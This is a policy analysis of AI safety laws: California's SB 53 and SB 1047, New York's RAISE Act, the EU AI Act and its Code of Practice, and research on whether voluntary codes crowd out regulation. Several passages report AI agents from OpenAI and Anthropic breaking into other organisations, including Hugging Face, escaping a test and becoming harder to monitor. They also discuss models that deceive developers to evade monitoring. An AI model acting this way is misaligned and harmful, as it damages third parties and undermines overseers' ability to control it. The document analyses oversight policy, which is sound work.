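| Must follow it | Promised, but the company could revise it | Yes, as written | Yes, but the company can revise it and publish its reasons |
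| Outside audit | No | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Specific safeguards | Detailed security and release rules for ASL-3 models | Protection against theft and a shutdown capability, with the rest left to reasonable care | None; the company describes its own |
| Duty to halt | Promised to stop training or hold back models until safeguards were ready | No release or ordinary use if the risk was unreasonable | None |

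SB 53 was stronger earlier in 2025. According to the committee, its supporters narrowed it to answer opponents' concerns. They dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who could include outside auditors and testers. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they used only internally.

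The revenue threshold leaves a gap because a well-funded new company could train an extremely capable model before it had much revenue. The company would have to report incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups were right to make a similar point, though they had their own reasons to want the law to burden their largest members less.

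The definition of an incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to evade its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, a model acting on its own initiative could count as an incident even if nobody was injured, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

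### How far the law went beyond the policies

In his 2026 account of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), Karnofsky wrote that requiring companies to have one is a large part of the most promising laws that have passed or nearly passed. He didn't think any law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause, and he thought legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does.

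Karnofsky's description fits SB 53 almost exactly. In its letter of support, which the committee reproduced, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. SB 1047 is a partial exception, because it would have required a shutdown capability, and both houses passed its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. He is still right that SB 1047 did not specify ambitious safeguards. It left almost everything to "reasonable care", and companies and courts would have argued for years over what that meant.

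If Karnofsky is right that legislators mainly require what companies already do, steadily adding to SB 53 will not lead to the later stages of Hubinger's plan, in which governments make tests of understanding mandatory. Legislators might require those tests after a disaster or a large change in public opinion, but then the disaster or the change in opinion would be the main cause.

SB 53 adds to the voluntary policies by prohibiting companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The law also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than Anthropic did in 2023, covering risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

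Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, but SB 53 still counts unsupervised AI cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks that a company's framework must address. Anthropic can change its policy at any time, but removing this requirement would take another act of the legislature or an overriding federal law.

The law gave no such protection to Anthropic's pause commitment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations instead of relying on its RSP. Any law that makes companies follow their own policies has this weakness, because a company that promises more in its legal framework risks more fines. It therefore has a reason to promise less there and put its more ambitious commitments in a document that the state doesn't enforce. SB 53 probably didn't cause Anthropic's retreat,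 since Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before Newsom signed the law.

Anthropic's earlier advice also casts doubt on SB 53, which the company supported in 2025, because the bill lacked an element Anthropic had called essential. Its August 2024 letter said a good law needed transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and minimal collateral damage. It warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. To make plans effective, it suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework, but the committee's account mentions no penalty for having a weak one, and nothing like SB 1047's use of a company's safety protocol to judge whether it had taken reasonable care.

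### New York and Illinois

By September 2025, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Like SB 53, it required a safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but the California committee found it stricter in several ways. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, and its whistleblower protection covered contractors. Fines for violating the transparency rules could reach $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum in California, and $30 million for a repeat. SB 53 went further in other ways, such as requiring a transparency report for each released model.

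New York's legislators passed those terms before Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments, so they show what the legislature would vote for but may differ from what companies must now do. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Developers must register from November 2026, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026).

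Legislators in both states, then, were willing to go further than the governor's final terms or the final bill. In 2023, Karnofsky treated political support for strict rules as either strong or weak, but support can differ between a legislature and a governor. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that treated responsible scaling policies as a minimum, and the governor vetoed it. Advocates trying to judge how strong a law can be should first consider the person most likely to block it.

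Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, provides for annual independent audits from 2028. This is better evidence that state laws can grow stronger, because audits go beyond what most companies had promised, and California had given them up twice, once through the veto and once in negotiation. But this is only one provision in one state, and the audits would start two years later than those in SB 1047. The audits' value also depends heavily on what the auditors must check. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass. Under SB 1047, auditors would also have assessed the steps a company had taken to meet its duty of reasonable care.

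In August 2024, Anthropic suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark was August 2026, so advocates can now ask the company which practices it considers established enough to write into law.

### Whether company policies made the laws possible

The policies clearly influenced the form of the laws. The contents of an SB 53 framework closely match METR's five parts of a good RSP. The match is weakest on response, because a company must explain how it reviews its safeguards before a release but does not have to commit to stopping if they are inadequate. Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

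Politicians also used the policies to argue for regulation. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him calling SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that would codify commitments the largest companies had already made. Supporters of RSPs had predicted that the policies would be used this way.

But several of those companies, including OpenAI and Google, opposed SB 1047, even though it would also have bound their competitors. OpenAI and Google both had frameworks by the summer of 2024. They could accept policies they had written and could change, but not one that a court might judge. Anthropic came closest to welcoming the bill, but it still wanted the state to let companies decide what the protocol contained. A year later, it was the only leading AI developer among SB 53's registered supporters.

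Both bills drew on the policies, so the policies also can't explain why one failed and the other passed. The veto explains the difference better. It led to the expert report, which recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting its recommendations. Wiener also learned from the veto roughly what Newsom would refuse to sign.

Lobbying explains some of the remaining difference. The committee attributed the removal of audits from SB 53 to opponents' concerns. The expert group's report can't explain that cut, because the group had emphasised independent evaluation. The final SB 53 also included much of what Anthropic had failed to get in 2024, including the 15-day reporting deadline, the exclusion of contractors and each company's freedom to decide what its policy contains. Anthropic was not necessarily responsible, since other companies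 and trade groups also wanted a weaker bill. Still, the outcome was much closer to Anthropic's July 2024 letter than to the bill that both houses had passed in 2024.

Public opinion seems to have mattered less. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener claimed in 2024 that polls repeatedly showed overwhelming support for SB 1047 from both parties. Wiener had an interest in saying so, and answers to such polls can depend heavily on how the pollster describes the bill. But if the claim was roughly true, public support was not enough to prevent the veto.

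California might have required written safety plans even without RSPs, since legislators often ask dangerous industries for them. But I think RSPs made it easier to pass a law requiring companies to have such policies, because they helped Wiener present both bills as modest and gave legislators a better idea of what to ask for. There is little sign that they made a stricter law easier to pass, and Anthropic used its experience of writing its own policy to argue against stricter terms.

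### What holding out would have cost

After the veto of SB 1047, very few safety advocates refused to back anything weaker. SB 53's registered supporters included Redwood Research, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the bill as a critical first step.

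If they had held out and defeated SB 53, California would have entered 2026 without enforceable safety frameworks, mandatory incident reports or the new protection for whistleblowers. That year, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations. The loss would have been real but fairly small, because the fines are low and the definition of an incident is narrow. The most valuable part of the law may have been the confidential summaries of internal risks. Without them, the state would have depended on companies to volunteer information about models that nobody outside the companies had seen.

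Holding out for a stronger law would have helped only if one passed later. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 and would remain governor until January 2027, so advocates who insisted on a similar bill would probably have waited at least two years from the veto. They would then have needed a more sympathetic governor and a legislature that still cared about the subject. That was a long time to go without any law if they expected dangerous AI within a few years. Waiting would have done less harm if they expected it much later, but then they would also have had more time to strengthen SB 53.

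A more realistic alternative was to hold out for particular provisions. Until shortly before it passed, SB 53 included independent audits and a $10 million maximum fine. Newsom might have signed a transparency bill that required audits, since his own experts had spoken well of independent evaluation, but he never received one. Advocates had little time to insist on keeping the audits. The decisive amendments were dated 5 September 2025, the committee heard the bill on 11 September, and the Senate gave its final approval two days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By then, refusing the cuts would have put the whole bill at risk for that year. Advocates who considered audits essential needed to say so, and to have allies ready to vote accordingly, before the last round of negotiation began.

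## Comparing the European route, where the law came first

In the European Union, legislators created the binding duty first and left the details for later. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks they create. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, set out how companies could meet that duty and drew much of its content from their RSPs.

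### A duty without instructions

The Act's strictest rules for AI models cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, when they carry "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the most powerful models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The training threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test.

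A developer of such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, known as adversarial testing. It must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, in the words of RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The other main duties are to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much, or which safeguards a model with a given ability needs.

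The Code fills that gap. Signing it is voluntary, but under Article 55, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. A company that refuses to sign therefore has more freedom over its methods but the same duty as one that signs.

RSPs appeared shortly before the duty became law. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations that ended in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its first policy. Williams and Freund count company frameworks among the Act's foundations and note that the Code's Safety and Security chapter makes the relevant provisions concrete. The influence of RSPs is much easier to see in that chapter than in the Act.

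### What the Code asks a company to do

The Safety and Security chapter first requires a company that signs to write a Safety and Security Framework, a document much like an RSP that describes how the company will keep systemic risks acceptable. The framework has to cover models in development as well as those on the market, as Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and review the framework at least once a year.

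When the company then looks for risks, it must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search systematically for others, a step Campos had found missing from RSPs. Like SB 53, the Code therefore covers cyberattacks even though Anthropic's policy no longer does.

The next step is analysis. During development, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, much as Anthropic promised in its first policy. Before release, it does a full assessment and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be in words instead of numbers, so the Code allows some of the vagueness that Campos complained about.

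The company compares the results with risk tiers, which resemble capability thresholds. It defines the tiers itself, mostly by what a model can do, and must include at least one that its model has not reached. For each tier, it describes the safeguards it expects to need. It must also leave a safety margin and explain how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company chooses the limit on acceptable risk, but it must state that limit and defend it to a regulator.

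The rule on holding back goes further than any current RSP described so far. A company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. The rule makes no exception for a company whose competitor is reckless, although a company might try to include a comparison with competitors in its own criteria.

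Anthropic signed the Code, so it is still committed to holding back in Europe even though it dropped its own pause commitment. The European commitment is weaker in one way. Anthropic's 2023 policy named specific security and release standards, but the Code lets each company decide what "acceptable" means.

The Code may also conflict with Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company can acknowledge significant risk and still justify a release. Under the Code, the company must find the risk acceptable before it proceeds. EU regulators could use a frank Risk Report as evidence against the company, so its lawyers may prefer a less frank one.

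By the time a company releases a model, it must send the AI Office a Model Report containing the assessment and its reasons for going ahead. It can submit the full report slightly late if it sends an interim one first. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports already contain broadly what a Model Report must include, so the extra burden on a company with a serious RSP is probably modest.

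Companies must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, which few RSPs promise. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as another that has already passed a full assessment, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exemption could matter a good deal while such evaluators remain scarce. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if it causes no deaths or injuries.

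*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) acknowledges in its recitals that the most effective methods for making these models safe remain "an evolving challenge". Hubinger faced the same problem, and wanted RSPs to leave a placeholder for safety tests nobody had invented. The Code set out the obligation first, in the expectation that the methods would improve.

### Who shaped it and who signed

Independent experts drafted the Code over about ten months. They divided the drafting among four working groups, as the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes, and revised each draft after comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists separate workshops for developers among the channels for feedback on the final text. Campaigners who monitor lobbying complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged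 access.

The clearest weakening was in the risks a company must assess. The second draft required companies to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights and democracy to a list of risks that companies might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because the draft neglected the right to reliable information. The final text partly fixed this by requiring companies to consider such risks when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones.

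Someone mainly worried about extinction gave up little here, because loss of control and weapons of mass destruction stayed on the compulsory list throughout. The concession was a serious loss for people whose main concern was discrimination.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

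Meta's refusal is a useful test of the European arrangement. If the Code had been purely voluntary, Meta could have ignored it without legal consequences. Instead, Meta has to satisfy the Commission in another way, and officials can use the Code as an obvious standard for judging whatever it offers. This is close to what Hubinger had hoped for, which was that governments would use the practice of willing companies to bind the unwilling ones.

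### Four months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

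The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, publicised them. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

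One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other about copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies received requests across both sets. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

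The summer's break-ins soon dominated the inquiry. At the end of July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen was less satisfied. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

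On 6 November, the AI Office therefore sent both companies a second round of questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. So far, the publicly known enforcement of the safety duties had consisted only of questions.

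If the Commission opens a case, it may have to argue that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act's duty to mitigate risk expressly includes risks from a model's development, but another article exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

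The answer matters beyond this case because some of the worst scenarios involve models that companies have never released. The Code clearly covers models in development, but if a narrow reading of the Act prevails, protection against those scenarios would depend largely on companies voluntarily signing the Code, the weakness the law was supposed to remove.

Verification is another weak point. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other campaigning groups warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is working on secure test environments, according to etailment. Until those are ready, it will rely heavily on evidence from companies.

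### What Europe adds to the stepping-stone claim

The European case supports the part of the stepping-stone claim that says company policies can supply the content of regulation. The Code's drafters had about a year to turn "assess and mitigate" into working instructions, and could borrow frameworks, thresholds and test schedules that companies already used. They added outside evaluation, a regulator with access to the reasoning, and a rule on holding back. In Karnofsky's terms, they treated company policies as a minimum.

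The European case gives much less support to the claim that RSPs create the political will for binding law. The EU had been working on the Act for more than two years before the first RSP appeared. When negotiators agreed on the duty covering the most capable models, companies had almost no record of following such policies, so that record can't have persuaded the negotiators. RSPs made the duty easier to apply, and perhaps easier for companies to accept, but the political will to impose it came from elsewhere.

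Because the law came first in Europe, advocates can draw only limited lessons from it for a country without such a law. Companies in Europe negotiated over the Code knowing that the legal duty would bind them even if the talks failed, so signing offered a clearer way to comply. Where no duty exists, a company that dislikes a draft can leave the talks, and officials have to persuade it to agree or pass a statute. The nearest American equivalent to the duty was the reasonable care requirement in SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed.

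Other countries could still benefit indirectly. A company that builds better safeguards for Europe may use them everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a model costs money. But it could also release a risky model elsewhere and keep it out of Europe. So far, the leading American developers have not left the European market. Most of them signed the Code, and the companies that received the first safety questions answered them, according to ECO. Answering questions takes little effort, though, and the Commission has yet to find out whether a company will withhold a valuable model because European law requires it.

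For advocates elsewhere, the order of events in Europe suggests asking for a short general duty, with a regulator and serious fines, before arguing about the details. Existing RSPs can then serve as a first draft of the detailed instructions. A legislature that enacts only those instructions, and lets each company rewrite them, has copied only the part of the European arrangement that voluntary RSPs already provided.

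## Testing whether weak measures displace stronger ones

Crowding out happens when a weak measure reduces demand for a stronger one or makes it politically harder to adopt. Akash feared in 2023 that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would crowd out stronger measures. AI policy is too new to show how often this happens, but companies in other industries have written voluntary codes for decades, and researchers have studied how those codes affect behaviour and support for legislation.

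### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when firms would restrain themselves to avoid regulation, using pollution as their example. Their 1998 working paper with the same title describes a game with three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a stricter rule. Campaigning is expensive because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, agree on a demand and lobby for it while the firms lobby against them. Finally, the firms sell their goods under whatever rules result.

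Firms can prevent a stricter law by cutting pollution just enough that campaigning for the law is no longer worth the cost to consumers. Suppose that if firms did nothing, consumers would spend 30 to win a law worth 100 to them, leaving them 70 better off. If firms instead make a voluntary cut worth 80, consumers could spend 25 on a campaign to raise the total to 105, but they would still be only 80 better off, so they don't campaign. The firms avoid the stricter law, and consumers end up with 80 instead of 70.

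In this model, the public can gain from a voluntary measure that prevents a law. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying greatly affects how well the other side's lobbying works. Firms regulate themselves only when campaigning is neither very expensive nor very cheap for consumers. If it is too expensive, firms can safely do nothing, and if it is very cheap, satisfying consumers in advance may cost firms more than the law would.

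In the model, the voluntary cut is binding, as when a firm builds cleaner equipment into its factory or sells an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest. That assumption fits AI badly. Anthropic's pause commitment, for instance, lasted 29 months. If the firms in the example could reduce their cut from 80 to 40 after the campaign ended, consumers would be worse off than if they had fought for the law at the start.

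Consumers in the model also know what the voluntary measure is worth to them. If they instead believed a cut was worth 80 when it was worth 20, they would stay home and lose the 70 they could have had. Campos feared that officials would overestimate RSPs in the same way.

Even when the assumptions hold, the voluntary measure is better for the public only in comparison with the law the public could realistically win. Maxwell and colleagues show that this law would be too weak, because each consumer leaves the campaigning to others. Someone who thinks a realistic AI law would still leave a high risk of extinction can take little comfort from a slightly better voluntary measure.

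To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues used American data on releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which no law restricted. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, after allowing for income, population and other differences. This fits the idea that firms clean up when a law seems more likely, although the states may have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

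Congress had also required companies to report their toxic releases starting in 1987. Maxwell and colleagues think this made campaigning cheaper and so increased the threat of regulation. They couldn't test the effect directly because nobody had collected release figures before the law. If they are right, a weak law can strengthen the demand for a better one. California's SB 53 might do this by giving campaigners published frameworks and risk summaries to criticise. Critics of weak laws tend to leave out this benefit.

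*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a few years in cleaning up a river may do limited damage, but a similar delay in regulating AI could be disastrous if dangerous systems arrive in the meantime.

### What voluntary measures do to support for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested crowding out directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They ran experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to firms' voluntary environmental programmes, recruiting the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation society. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The results for activists and officials are more worrying, because they are the people who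 would have to notice that a voluntary measure was inadequate.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This partly supports Hubinger's expectation that a few holdouts would make the case for a law obvious. It also means advocates could weaken that case by persuading the last few companies to sign. Meta's refusal to sign the European Code may have helped people who want binding rules.

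Experiments published in 2019 give a better idea of how large the effect could be. Participants considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Some could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Later experiments varied which policy people considered first, and tested a similar pair of policies on retirement saving. The table gives the share of people who supported the stricter policy.

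| Participants and stricter policy | Without the nudge, or before it | With the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, carbon tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| The same 800, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, painful tax and energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same 802, painful tax and unrelated retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 people, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
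| The same 1,208, larger social security tax | 59% | 41% |
| 641 public-policy graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| The same 641, larger social security tax | 64% | 54% |

Where two rows share a sample, the researchers divided the participants between the versions. In the 800-person experiment, a direct repeat of the first experiment found a smaller drop, which could have been due to chance. The drops for the painful version in that experiment and for social security among the graduates could also have been due to chance. The other results are fairly consistent. The unrelated nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Expertise didn't prevent the effect, which also appeared among the graduates, over half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy.

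The last experiment tested whether telling people that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions would prevent the drop in support for the tax. Support for the tax was 72% among people who were told this first, compared with 60% among those who considered the nudge first and 70% among those who considered the tax first. Support for the nudge hardly changed. This is good evidence in favor of Campos's request that every RSP begin by admitting that the company cannot show it to be sufficient. It suggests that advocates of a weak measure can say plainly that it is weak without losing support for it.

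All of these choices were hypothetical, and nobody was lobbying the participants. A 15-point fall in support doesn't mean a law becomes 15 points less likely to pass. SB 1047 was popular, according to its sponsor, but Newsom vetoed it.

Some evidence also suggests that weak measures can build support for stronger ones. In two studies, announcing that a company had changed its practices on a contested subject, such as cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry, could increase public support for a law requiring the same practice, although the effect depended on people's politics. A company's decision may persuade some people that a problem is serious enough to need a law.

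These findings are compatible if a voluntary measure helps a law that requires the same thing and hurts a law that requires much more. A cage-free egg law requires all farms to do what some already do, whereas a carbon tax requires far more change than a nudge does. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation, but it fits what happened in California, where SB 53 mainly required companies to do what several were already doing. If the explanation is right, an RSP could help pass a modest law but make it harder to pass the stricter law that people worried about extinction think is necessary.

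### What happened in the chemical industry

The best-studied voluntary programme of this kind is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People mostly blamed the whole industry for what its worst members did, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

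Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. Nobody outside the company had to check the results. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

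King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using government data on 3,606 plants. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. In 1990, companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox had expected this, because such companies have more to gain from looking like the others. They describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

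Members then reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which interviewed Lenox. He was sceptical of self-regulation but thought some strategies could solve the problem. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

The companies that joined were different from the start, so slower improvement among members doesn't show that membership slowed them down. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used statistical methods to try to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, following 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. In an earlier draft, several of their calculations showed members' plants raising their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9% relative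 to the others, while the average plant was cutting its own by 6% a year. They warned against relying on programmes that had neither outside certification nor penalties.

An RSP resembles a Responsible Care code in that the company decides what counts as adequate, judges its own progress and usually faces no penalty for falling short. But AI companies publish their frameworks, and outsiders such as Stelling and colleagues grade them line by line, which makes it harder for a company to hide poor practices behind its framework. Outsiders also have only about a dozen companies to watch, whereas Responsible Care had 160 members in King and Lenox's data by 1996.

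Together, the chemical results and the survey experiments suggest that a code can reassure the public without making companies safer. Advocates therefore can't assume that a policy's direct benefits will make up for any law it displaces, because those benefits may be close to zero. Anthropic's jailbreak protections suggest that an RSP can have larger benefits, at least at one company.

The nuclear power industry offers a more encouraging comparison. After an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute was voluntary, but it had power because it could report a plant to a regulator that could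 close it, and AI companies in the United States have no such regulator.

### A voluntary scheme that came before a law

Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* claims that voluntary commitments are among the best historical routes to regulation. Responsible Care is a fair test of this claim because a binding law came soon after the programme. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, and section 112(r) of the amended act required companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that Responsible Care had much in common with these requirements.

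The order of events fits Hubinger's account, and so does the similarity between the code and the law. But Coglianese and Nash also report that the industry's representatives drew up Responsible Care while Congress was already deliberating. The companies could therefore expect a law. Bhopal had given both the industry and Congress a reason to act, and Congress might have passed much the same law without Responsible Care.

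By 1990, Union Carbide had cited Responsible Care as a reason for refusing to adopt stricter environmental practices, according to a source that Maxwell and colleagues quote. The same voluntary scheme can therefore serve as both a model for a modest law and an excuse for avoiding anything stronger.

Even a clear success would be weak evidence that voluntary commitments are among the *best* routes to regulation. Testing that would require comparing industries that adopted voluntary codes with similar industries that did not, and counting how many in each group ended up with effective laws. If 30 out of 100 industries in each group got such laws, the codes would have made no difference, even though a law followed a code in 30 cases.

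The chemical case, like the European one, supports the narrower claim that company practice can supply the details of a law. An advocate who backs a voluntary policy still needs another source of pressure to get the law passed.

### Trading state laws for a federal standard

A weak measure can also displace a strong one by legal force. Through preemption, a federal law or order blocks US states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. This can prevent a stronger state law even if public support for that law stays the same.

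In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal framework that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect about three weeks later.

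The 2025 provision would have blocked state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place. A bill that combined preemption with a modest federal standard might attract more support, because undecided legislators could say they were replacing the state laws instead of abolishing them. Opponents of regulation would then be accepting a weak federal standard in order to end state regulation.

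An advocate offered that trade should first find out whether the federal standard is a minimum or a maximum. If it is a minimum, states can add to it, and Illinois can still require independent audits from 2028. A maximum would rule out those audits and anything stricter that California or New York might pass later. It could still be worth accepting if the federal rules were much stronger than the state ones, or came with a capable regulator. But a standard that only matches SB 53 would give advocates little that they don't already have in California.

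They would also lose the chance to improve the state laws. Suppose, for illustration, that those laws remove 2% of the risk today and have a 30% chance of growing into laws that remove 10%. Their expected reduction is then 4.4%. A federal law that removes 3% is better than the present state laws, but it is a bad trade unless Congress is fairly likely to strengthen it. The estimate most worth debating is the chance that Congress returns to the subject, since companies that have just escaped fifty sets of state rules would have strong reason to oppose reopening the law.

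OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026, though it had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). The call came after the attack on Hugging Face, and in the same week a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the attack. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms offer more as the threat of regulation grows, and OpenAI's timing fits that. A company that expects some law anyway also has good reason to want a single national one. Safety advocates can test how much the offer is worth by asking OpenAI whether it would accept national rules that left stricter state laws in place.

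### The White House Accord

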